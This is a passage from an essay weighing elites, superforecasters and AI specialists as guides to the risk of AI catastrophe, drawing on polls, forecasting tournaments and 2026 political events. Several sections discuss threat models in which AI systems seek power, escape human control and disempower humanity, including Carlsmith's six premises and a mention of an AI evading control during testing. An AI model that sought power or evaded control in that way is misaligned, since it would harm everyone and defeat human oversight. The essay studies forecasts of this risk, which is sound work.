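Concern about AI has grown faster among business people. BriefGlance's *AI's Meteoric Rise Reshapes Global Business Risk Landscape in 2026* (2026) describes a survey by the insurer Allianz of more than 3,300 risk managers and similar experts, in which AI rose from tenth to second among business risks in a single year. But a risk manager's job is to protect one company, and AI can badly hurt a company without threatening the rest of the world.

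### Politicians in late 2026

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has now gone well past Obama's answer. On 30 November 2026, he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a speech his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He warned that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to win support for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. This is an explicit statement of the second level. However, *Business Quarter* reported in December that he wanted international principles before a domestic bill.

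In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain traits that might lead to it, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to a November article in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine. The magazine objects that the bill would make criminals of people who build the AI we already have. Congress hasn't passed it. Sanders and Casar are at the fourth level, and their bill is far more detailed than what the signatories of 2025 had to agree on.

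David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, shows how the other side argues. In November, Dario Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a waiting period before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had raised a similar suspicion in 2023. The worry is fair, but a company could exploit a real danger for its own gain, so Nora can learn almost as little about Sacks's credence from this remark as she could about Schneier's from his signature.

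The division doesn't follow party lines. Bannon, on the right, and Sanders, on the left, both want to stop superintelligence, while Sacks belongs to a Republican administration that Bannon generally supports. Few prominent people in this debate now deny that the danger deserves study. They disagree about whether governments can be trusted to deal with it, how much to slow AI development, and whether a rival country would slow down too.

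### Why did opinion move?

One explanation for the change is that AI systems provided new evidence. In 2013, a machine that could write a decent essay on any subject was speculative, and by 2023 anyone with a browser could use one. Another explanation is that generalists finally heard arguments that had been available for years. A third is that people deferred to prestigious figures, adjusting their own views or at least their public remarks when they saw that Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the leading AI companies were worried.

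All three things happened within a few months in 2023, so their timing doesn't help separate their effects. People who had heard the arguments early are better evidence. Bill Gates and Peter Norvig knew of the problem by about 2013 but thought it too early to act, and both signed the 2023 statement. Arguments they had known for a decade can't easily explain why they signed then. In Norvig's case the new systems are the obvious reason, and as an AI researcher he had a better view of them than most signatories. Gates's case is less clear. He had declared himself concerned by January 2015, after Bostrom's book and long before chatbots worked well, so argument probably explains much of his change of mind. Rice, who served in Obama's White House and signed the 2025 statement, also fits the first explanation, since Obama had rested his answer on timing, though she may have had other reasons.

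There is also good evidence that people pass prestige along deliberately. A LessWrong page called *Social proof of existential risks from AGI* lists worried politicians, including Ursula von der Leyen, António Guterres and Rishi Sunak, alongside scientists and technology executives. Such a list isn't dishonest, and Beckstead often recommends deferring to specialists. But if a former president signs because Hinton did, her signature adds no evidence to his. Even if the 700 people who signed at the 2025 launch had each thought about the question, a correlation of 0.3 between their errors would make them equivalent to only about 3.3 independent judges.

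Politicians may instead be following voters. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that politicians respond to what they think their constituents want, and cites a 2025 poll in which extinction came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. A politician who only followed voters would talk about jobs, surveillance and children. Sanders does talk about jobs, but he also met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026, seven months before he and Casar introduced their bill. He seems to have listened to an argument, although Transformer points out that he had already made a career of opposing unaccountable billionaires, so he had reason to like it.

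In a poll by Tegmark's institute, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This finding is more useful than Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. In the same poll, 5% supported unregulated development, but a person can want regulation and still want to win a race.

The three explanations make different predictions, which somebody could test.

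| If opinion moved because of | Those who moved most should be | Later on |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | People who knew the arguments but thought them premature | Worry rises and falls with what the systems do |
| Old arguments | People who had never heard them | Worry lasts, and people can explain how a catastrophe would happen |
| Prestige | People who admire the signatories | Worry fades if the famous names change their minds |

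The World Economic Forum already surveys more than a thousand leaders every year, so it could run the test cheaply. It could show a random third of them a record of an AI system evading control during testing, another third the old arguments with the authors' names removed, and the rest only a list of who is worried. Everyone would state a probability before, immediately after, and a few months later, and explain in a few sentences how things might go wrong. Scott Alexander's essay experiment was a rough version of the second group, and the half-point shift he found is too small to explain a change in national policy.

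Without such a test, the shift should move Nora less than it would if she knew that elites were responding to evidence. Suppose she starts with a 5% credence that the risk is serious. If elites respond to evidence, she thinks they had an 80% chance of becoming worried if the risk is serious and a 20% chance if it isn't. If they follow prestige, the chance was 50% either way. If she were sure that they respond to evidence, her odds would rise fourfold and her credence to about 17%. If she considers the two explanations equally likely, the chances average 65% and 35%, and her credence rises only to about 9%.

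### What should a follower of the rule have believed in 2013?

Even if elites have come round to what LessWrong was saying in 2013, that doesn't show that people who deferred to elites then were misled. Elite agreement is evidence that LessWrong was right only to someone who trusts elites, so a critic of deference can't rely on it. The critic would have to appeal directly to the evidence about AI, which hasn't settled whether a catastrophe will happen.

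The opposite argument, that the rule works because elites changed their minds when the evidence changed, depends on the first of the three explanations being right. If elites were following prestige, they might just as easily have adopted a false view.

A better test is what the rule recommended at the time. Simply copying what trustworthy people already thought would have given almost no guidance, since few of them had thought about AI risk. A few dozen graduates polled in 2013 would have talked a lot about science fiction films. Beckstead's actual rule is to defer to trustworthy people's hypothetical opinion, and he guessed that they would take LessWrong more seriously without sharing its confidence.

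If Nora had started with odds of 1:1,000 and guessed that well-informed elites would treat the arguments as ten times more likely to look so good if the danger was real than if it was not, she would have ended at about 1%. If she had guessed fifty times, she would have ended near 5%. But the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project stayed close to 0.1% after a median of eighty hours, so she could also have defended a guess that the arguments would barely move people. The rule would therefore have allowed any answer between 0.1% and 5%, depending on how she imagined people reacting.

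What she should have done depended less on the figure. In 2014, Hawking and his co-authors counted four small institutes doing serious research on the dangers. At 0.1%, she could reasonably have thought four was too few for a danger to everybody alive, and at 5% she would have been sure. She would have supported more research, perhaps with money or a change of career, and told people in government to follow the subject. She would not have called for a halt to AI, because nothing suggested that a broad coalition would have backed one after hearing the case.

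This was better than most of the reference group managed, but much less than Yudkowsky wanted. Elites have since ended up in roughly the same place. They accept that the danger is worth studying, and many of them want governments to act, but hardly any have publicly adopted Yudkowsky's confidence that things will go badly. So Beckstead's guess about what elites would have thought has held up quite well, at least if the new systems only made people look at the old arguments. If the systems were themselves new evidence, elites in 2023 had more to go on than LessWrong did in 2013, and their later view doesn't show what they would have thought ten years earlier.

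### The cost of waiting

Deferring to elites can eventually give a good answer but give it too late. Lewis concedes that modesty "introduces a lag", because someone who defers has to wait for their peers to absorb new information, while someone who judges the arguments directly can change their mind as soon as they hear a good one. He adds that being fast often matters as much as being right. On AI the wait was long. Muehlhauser asked in 2013 whether elites would cope, the extinction statement came ten years later, and Burnham hopes to get his compact in 2027.

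Deference can also make everyone wait longer for average opinion to reflect the evidence. Suppose the first person to speak about a risk puts it at 1%, and everyone after that looks at good evidence and privately thinks 10%. If each person reports only their own impression, the average report is 9.1% after ten people. If each instead reports a figure that gives 80% of the weight to the average of the earlier reports and 20% to their own impression, the average is only about 4% after ten people, about 6% after a hundred, and still below 8% after a thousand.

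Lewis's advice to report the credence based on one's own impression would remove this delay if people followed it. In 2013 they mostly didn't, because a worried person risked looking foolish. The 2023 statement may have done some good just by getting people to report credences of their own.

Someone also has to write the books that others later defer to, and Lewis wonders whether most people could spend a career on an unpopular idea without coming to believe it. If they couldn't, a community may need some overconfident members, and it would lose some of this work under a rule that made everyone well calibrated.

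Lewis, however, argues that AI is one success among many contrarian claims. In 2017, when a critic cited the record of Yudkowsky's circle, he replied that he saw little success in it beyond one big win on AI. He said that specialists on free will, consciousness, quantum mechanics and the existence of God were usually unimpressed by the circle's answers, and that decision theorists had been lukewarm at best about its ideas on decision theory.

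How bad this record is depends on how we count the unsettled claims. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of attempts, then dividing. If the circle has made ten bold claims and only the one about AI was right, the estimate for its next claim is 2/12, or 17%. If the other nine are unresolved and only AI counts, the estimate is 2/3, or 67%, though it rests on a single case. Lewis leans towards counting the nine as failures because specialists reject them. But by that measure AI risk would have counted as a failure in 2013, when most AI specialists who mentioned it thought it a low priority. So his point is some reason not to trust the circle on everything, but a weaker reason than it seems to ignore it on questions that specialists have barely studied.

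The bigger weakness in counting claims is that some matter much more than others. Suppose Nora hears twenty unusual warnings, expects one to be right, and can't tell which. Acting on all twenty is worthwhile if the benefit from the right one is greater than the money and effort spent on all of them. That is almost never true of theories about diet or quantum mechanics, but it is easily true of a danger that might kill everyone when acting means funding a few researchers. Nora can act early while giving each warning only a 5% chance of being right, so she doesn't have to abandon deference. The delay Lewis concedes is in belief, and it does the most harm to people who won't act on a warning until they believe it.

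Anyone who issues a warning can say that the stakes are enormous, and people who believed every such claim would spend all their time and money on warnings. Nora can instead check how much the first step costs and what she would learn from it. A few research posts in 2013 were cheap and would have produced arguments for others to test. The ban that Sanders and Casar propose is expensive and hard to reverse, and at 5% she would want to know much more before supporting it. Getting evidence earlier makes the decision depend less on whether elites have noticed the risk yet.

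## Are trained forecasters a better choice?

Beckstead picks his reference group by signs such as IQ, degrees and business success, none of which directly measures judgment. Superforecasters are also generalists, but they have a better credential because they qualified through scored predictions. They also fit his last indicator, success in a competitive field where people win by predicting accurately. Nora could ask superforecasters instead of Ivy League graduates.

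### Specialists, generalists and simple formulas

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades studying how well political experts predict. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and collected tens of thousands of forecasts from them. For a typical question, the experts gave the probabilities that something would stay the same, increase or decrease, and Tetlock later checked the forecasts against what happened.

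He also had them forecast outside their own specialism, so an authority on the Soviet Union might have to predict Canadian politics. There they were educated people who followed the news, which makes them a fair stand-in for Beckstead's elites. They did about as well as the specialists. Both groups easily beat a sample of Berkeley undergraduates, but both were less accurate than formulas that projected recent trends forward. So Nora would have done about as well asking generalists about politics as asking specialists, but she would have done better by extending recent trends.

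Tetlock studied a subject in which specialists have a weak record, so his results give no reason to think that generalists match physicists on physics. Habits of thought mattered more than credentials. People who combined many ideas and doubted their own conclusions forecast better than people who explained most events with one big theory. This finding gives some support to Jonah Sinick's point that a capable person's belief often rests on many weak arguments and may be sounder than it looks in debate.

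Superforecasters came out of Tetlock's next project. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 on questions that had definite answers, usually within months. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team of more than 2,000 volunteers, the Good Judgment Project. After the first year, the project's organisers put roughly the most accurate 2% into separate teams and called them superforecasters. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the results.

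Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which suggests that they weren't just lucky. Sung Won Sohn, by contrast, seems to have been lucky when he topped the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel of economists. The 2025 paper also says that most superforecasters qualified through the original tournament, and the rest through a public forecasting website run by Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project.

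The evidence is weak for the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%. The analysts traded on an internal prediction market where they chose their own questions, and nobody knows whether they were forecasting on their own subjects or others.

### How well calibrated are actual elites?

People are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The people Beckstead has in mind rarely enter tournaments, so there is less evidence about their calibration. The best evidence comes from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), in which the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were studying at four institutions for senior staff, including the US National War College, and more than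 90% of most cohorts took part, so the sample wasn't limited to the most willing. Each participant gave probabilities for 30 to 40 statements, most of them about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

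Friedman scored them with the Brier score, the squared distance from the truth used in the example of Adam, Beatrice and the oaks. Anyone can score 0.25 by answering 50% to every question. The average official scored 0.28, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25. They could tell on the whole which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence wiped out that advantage. Someone who says 90% about statements of which only 57% are true scores 0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9², or about 0.35. Saying 57% would have scored about 0.245. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have improved their scores by being less certain about everything.

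When 775 people recruited online took the survey given to one War College cohort, they were about as overconfident as the officials. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers did clearly better than the officials, but they were overconfident too. Things they called 95% likely happened about 85% of the time.

Officials also leaned towards saying yes. Friedman showed half of them a statement, such as that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half its reverse. The two average probabilities should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. So if Nora asks her group whether AI will cause a catastrophe, their answers may imply a higher probability of catastrophe than if she asks whether humanity will avoid one.

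Beckstead could fairly object that these were quick answers, and Friedman's experiment partly supports him. Friedman gave a randomly chosen group of the officials a short explanation of how overconfident earlier cohorts had been, which took them two minutes. They scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for the others, almost entirely because they became more cautious. They would still have scored better by answering 50% to everything.

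Friedman advises officials to treat a 90% hunch as closer to 60%, and a 10% hunch as closer to 40%. That suits questions like his, but for rare disasters, moving a tiny probability towards 40% would make the estimate much worse. Nora can conclude from the study that elites are better at ranking claims than at putting numbers on them.

### A tournament about extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. From June to October, the two groups made forecasts on 172 questions, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade each other. The organisers paid bonuses for doing this well.

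The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. The relative gap was smaller for all dangers combined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives median estimates for extinction by 2100 of 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. For catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 9% and 20%.

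Someone who deferred to the superforecasters would therefore fall well short of the third level of endorsement, a probability of at least several per cent, while deferring to the AI experts would more or less reach it. But when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 between the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, so Nora would get much the same advice from either if she only wanted to know where to donate.

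Participants argued for four months, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, because nobody would ever embarrass them by scoring their forecasts about 2100. They note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The overestimate does suggest that they mostly heard from each other. The pattern in their forecasts is weaker evidence, since someone who thinks the danger is decades away should give ordinary forecasts for next year.

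Participants blamed the quality of the discussion. One wrote that his group barely argued. Another recalled that comments on a forecast often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. This can't be the full explanation, because the sceptics in the institute's later project, *Roots of Disagreement*, spent a median of eighty hours on it and hardly changed their views either.

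The AI experts' 3% may also partly reflect which experts took part. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Experts who stayed for months to debate human extinction are probably more open to unusual ideas than their colleagues.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public that the institute ran alongside the tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. An employee of the institute expected superforecasters to be much less sensitive to this, since they are used to probabilities, but added that hardly anyone has studied how people forecast rare events. The difference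 between 0.38% and 3% may therefore partly reflect what feels like a small number to different people.

### How the forecasts have done so far

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Several questions were about AI progress, including four about well-known benchmarks. Three of the four were about scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (dozens of school and university subjects) and QuALITY (reading long texts). The fourth was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

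| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters far more. If Nora had thought the two groups equally likely to be better judges of AI, she should now lean towards the experts. A single burst of progress in language models lies behind all four results. Counting them as one surprise, with the average probabilities, gives odds of about 2.5 to 1 for the experts. Multiplying the four ratios, as if the surprises were separate, gives about 65 to 1, which is too strong.

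Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, because the experts did worse on the questions outside AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. So the experts may have done better on AI because they expect technologies in general to advance fast, rather than because they understand AI better.

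Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average would have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament. That is good evidence that it matters whom one consults. But as in Tetlock's first study, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everybody's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical forecaster, but it didn't beat the trend formula either.

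### Six steps to catastrophe

In 2022 and 2023, Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith breaks the danger from AI into six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it: (1) by 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that plan and act capably in the world; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) building systems that stay under control will be much harder than building ones that merely look attractive; (4) some of these systems will seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this will escalate until humanity permanently loses its power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

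Carlsmith compares the results with his own numbers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Capable systems are possible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Keeping them under control is much harder | 40% | 58% |
| They do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity loses its power | 40% | 5% |
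| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

Multiplying the first three rows gives the superforecasters a 42% chance that people will have strong reasons to build systems that are very hard to control, against Carlsmith's 21%. But given those three premises, they put the chance that things escalate to a permanent loss of human power at 1.25%, while he puts it at 26%. This stage depends less on computer science than on how quickly governments and companies notice trouble and react. That is closer to the political events on which superforecasters earned their reputation, so I would be slower to discount their opinion here than their forecasts of test scores.

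The last row, whether a world run by machines would be a catastrophe, is largely a question of ethics, and Carlsmith sees little reason to defer to forecasters about it. If the superforecasters had shared his 95%, multiplying their numbers would give about 0.5% instead of 0.2%. Both are below the 1% they gave when they estimated the overall probability directly. Medians of separate answers needn't multiply to the median of the overall answer, but the fivefold gap between 0.2% and 1% also suggests that a chain of premises can lead people to give lower figures than they otherwise would.

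They gave even higher figures for a longer period. They thought there was a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches people across the board, by 2070. If it arrived by then, they thought there was a 6% chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4%, about six times the tournament's 0.38% for extinction by 2100. Nora can't just look up what superforecasters think of AI risk, because the answer depends on which outcome and date she has in mind.

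Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little. The written reviews hadn't moved him much, he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on long-run questions, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people worrying less than he does. But he accepted that he had to lower it somewhat, because higher figures from the superforecasters would have made him more worried. Before Nora consults anyone, she can write down what she would conclude from each possible answer, and if none would change her mind, she has no reason to ask.

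### The forecasters change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has regularly surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so their answers are more considered than those of the World Economic Forum's respondents, who could finish in two minutes.

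The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports results from the eighth survey, which ran in April and May 2026. Its milestone is a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

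This is a prediction about what a panel will say, which isn't quite a prediction about AI. The institute had to revise its account of an earlier, similarly framed question after readers objected. The milestone is also very demanding, since a single occupation in which AI lags is enough to delay it. A system could be dangerous long before it outperformed the best professionals at every desk job.

The superforecasters have moved toward the experts' view. The panel rates AI's expected effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap. On one measure the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. They expect AI to be able to do software tasks that take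 a person eight hours, with 80% reliability, by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030.

So the people whom AI surprised most in 2025 have since changed their views the most. A good reference group should do this, and it makes Beckstead's argument that trustworthy people would come round if they saw the evidence more plausible. About 70% of superforecasters expect AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive, compared with 58% of the experts, so the change in their views doesn't mean they now find AI more dangerous.

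### Does skill on short questions carry over?

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within months, but Nora's question about a danger may not be resolved for decades. She could comfortably defer to them if she could show that accuracy on short-term questions goes with accuracy on long-term ones. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence and found no good data either way, according to *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?*, a post on the EA Forum.

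The 2022 tournament offered a partial test. The institute sorted the participants by their accuracy on the 38 answered questions and compared their views on the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so the best short-run forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the rest. If the best forecasters had clustered around one figure, Nora could have given that figure more weight. But 38 questions may be too few to separate skill from luck, so short-run skill might still carry over to long-run questions even though this comparison didn't show it.

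More questions of this kind wouldn't settle the matter quickly. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many unrelated disasters a 0.4% chance and another gives each a 3% chance. Each disaster that doesn't happen multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 0.996/0.97, or about 1.027. Starting from even odds, it would take roughly 113 disasters that never happen to reach 20 to 1. Nora is asking about only one possible catastrophe, so if AI doesn't cause it by 2100, that will be almost no evidence about which group was right.

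Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, saw this problem before the tournament began. Feedback comes too slowly, and earlier events that could stand in for the distant one are hard to find. The tournament therefore rewarded people on long-run questions for predicting other participants' answers. This method gives forecasters a reason to take care now, and some evidence suggests that people who do well at it are also accurate on short-run questions. Those who did best at it gave lower estimates of risk from every source. But the method has the same weakness as choosing judges by their closeness to the crowd.

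There is also reason to expect the skill to carry over badly. Most tournament questions end with nothing dramatic happening, which is why the no-change formula did so well. Someone with a steady preference for the status quo can therefore build an excellent record in ordinary years that is poor evidence of how they would do in an extraordinary one. A study of about a million answered questions on four forecasting platforms supports this concern. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the crowds' probabilities generally matched how often things happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

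Even so, superforecasters have an advantage over Beckstead's other elites because they know from feedback how often they are wrong, which most of Friedman's officials had never found out. But nobody has shown that superforecasters are better judges of AI extinction than the experts in the same tournament, so Nora has no strong reason to pick one group. The plain average of the two groups' estimates, 0.38% and 3%, is about 1.7%, and the geometric mean is about 1.1%. Either would do, and the choice between them matters much less than it did for Lewis's credence in extrasensory perception.

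### Programs that forecast

Several companies now use language models as forecasters. The models search for news about a question, work through the considerations and produce a probability. Such programs compete with people on the forecasting website Metaculus. The Metaculus Cup is, according to the site, its most popular tournament for humans, and bots can enter but can't win prizes. De Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* on 22 August that a bot was leading the summer Cup and that AI held five of the top ten places. A year earlier he had thought the best language models couldn't compete with the best people. He has an interest in the matter because he has been working with Preseen, a company whose program came third in the spring Cup.

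Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too small a margin to distinguish from chance. They had led by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still each beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points, which resembles Mannes and colleagues' finding that, among economists, a few well-chosen judges beat a crowd that includes everyone.

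In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported much the same in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, its own test of AI forecasting. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* disputes such claims. The company says nobody has yet had its superforecasters and AI answer the same questions at the same time under the same rules, and that Metaculus's professionals are a different group. It sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its demand for a direct comparison is reasonable. *The copier line* reports a more awkward finding about the test, which is that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it.

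Some specialists already consult AI forecasting programs. In July 2026, Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published forecasts from three AI companies alongside forecasts from the Metaculus community and, for six events, from the group's own expert survey.

AI forecasters would be an unusual reference group, but an excellent one for finding out what people would think if they had your evidence, which is the hardest part of Beckstead's rule. Nora can show a program her evidence in seconds and ask for a probability with and without her notes. She can also remove the authors' names, or swap in an equally polished argument for a false claim, the comparison missing from Scott Alexander's essay experiment. She can repeat these tests a hundred times without tiring anyone.

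But running one model a hundred times doesn't produce a hundred independent judgments. The nine models in the earlier study were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and forecasting programs often run on the same few underlying models. Their scores also come from short-term questions, so the doubt about superforecasters applies equally to them. On AI risk, the companies that train the models have a large stake in the answer. A model's training text includes the LessWrong essays, the dismissals and the extinction statement, so the probability it gives may reflect which of these appeared most often. Beckstead also wants people whose trustworthiness many others would accept, and few heads of state would accept an AI program's estimate of how dangerous AI is.

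Nora could use the programs to make predictions that people can check. Researchers could have the programs predict how a panel of superforecasters or graduates will answer after reading an essay, then give the panel the essay. Within a few weeks, they would know which programs can predict the panel's reactions and which only repeat its earlier opinion. A program that did this well would give Nora a fair guess at what her reference group would think, and she could spend her fee money on real readers where the guess surprised her.

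## Are the nearest specialists a better choice?

Superforecasters know how often they are wrong, but few of them build AI systems. Specialists, people who work on a subject close to the question, might make a better reference group because they have direct experience with AI. In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser wanted to compare his pessimism about advanced AI with experts' views, but he found a problem with every group he considered.

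### Who had studied the question?

In *Is my view contrarian?*, he began with the hundred most-cited authors in AI. A recent poll suggested that they were more hopeful than he was. But his impression was that AI researchers knew a lot about current methods, especially in their own subfields, and had usually thought little about AI's long-run effects on the world.

So Muehlhauser turned to people who had thought about AI's consequences. They had no shared credential, and he called them "scholastic experts" because they knew the usual arguments and evidence but nobody had shown that they predicted well. A weather forecaster who is right more often than other people is an expert in a stronger sense. As far as Muehlhauser knew, none of the people who had studied AI's consequences, himself included, had a record like that, even on short-term questions about politics or technology.

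He also worried that people's views affect whether they become specialists. Someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away is unlikely to make it their career, so the people who do will tend to expect it soon. People who worry about AI can also be more likely to study its dangers. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 AI researchers think AI is very dangerous, and 20% of them switch to studying the danger, along with 1% of the others. Then 20 of the 29 people who study the danger, or 69%, think AI is very dangerous, compared with 10% of the original 1,000 researchers. Nora would learn very little from their agreement.

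Muehlhauser had made this point about theologians, most of whom believed in God before they knew the arguments. A commenter replied that people who don't believe in dangerous AI rarely study it, so by the same reasoning he shouldn't dismiss the many AI researchers who work on other things. Another commenter called the analogy false, because children learn to believe in God at home but nobody raises them to fear AI. A third replied that children can learn that fear from *The Terminator*. A fourth pointed out that people who get their ideas from films expect machines to go on a homicidal rampage, and few of them realise that a machine could wipe us out through indifference.

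The critics are right that most specialists in AI risk probably heard the arguments before they were convinced. But the selection effect doesn't depend on childhood belief. It requires only that people who find the arguments weak go back to their other work. AI research has its own selection effect, because anyone who thinks AI will probably kill everybody has a good reason not to build it.

In an email that Muehlhauser quotes, Holden Karnofsky wrote that he would worry if most people who had studied a subject more than he had, and who generally thought as he did, believed he was wrong. He would worry less about disagreeing with specialists in a clearly dysfunctional field with a bad record. By this test, Muehlhauser had some reason to doubt himself, because he thought he was unusually pessimistic even among people who reasoned well and had thought long and hard about AI.

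### Explosives experts and physicists

Lewis had the same difficulty choosing between the explosives experts, who would have doubted that an atomic bomb was possible, and the physicists who were building one. In hindsight, the question was clearly more about physics than explosives. But Lewis concedes that deciding what a question is about means partly answering it yourself. People who worry about AI tend to see themselves as the physicists, and AI researchers who don't worry could do the same.

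One remedy, which Lewis takes from the engineer Eric Drexler, is to work out for yourself how the considerations fit together but defer to others on how strong each one is. His example is space travel. Astronomers and the early rocket scientists agreed on how much acceleration a spacecraft would need, but disagreed about whether anyone could build an engine to provide it, which astronomers knew little about. If you had asked astronomers whether space travel was possible, they would have given a confident wrong answer. Splitting the question up would have let you ask each group about the part it understood.

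Nora could split up AI risk in the same way. She might ask AI researchers how likely companies are to build powerful systems they can't control, and ask people who have studied governments, wars and industrial accidents how likely it is that nobody would stop such systems in time. If the researchers say 40% and the others say 10%, she gets 4%. If she asks the researchers both questions and they say 40% and 50%, she gets 20%, which is five times as high only because she asked different people the second question.

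When no suitable experts are close to the question, Lewis falls back on more distant ones, as he did with his estimate for doctors. For AI, these might be people who study safety at nuclear plants or in laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. They know how often careful organisations make serious mistakes, though not whether an AI company could correct one. If the camps can't agree and the ablest people don't even lean towards one answer, Lewis thinks there is little hope of doing better than they have.

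### Experts outside their field

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested the idea and found that it didn't work. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2018) uses him as an example of an expert who passes judgment in a field where he isn't competent. Pauling would easily have met Beckstead's standards for a trustworthy person, so a reference group of distinguished people can include many such trespassers.

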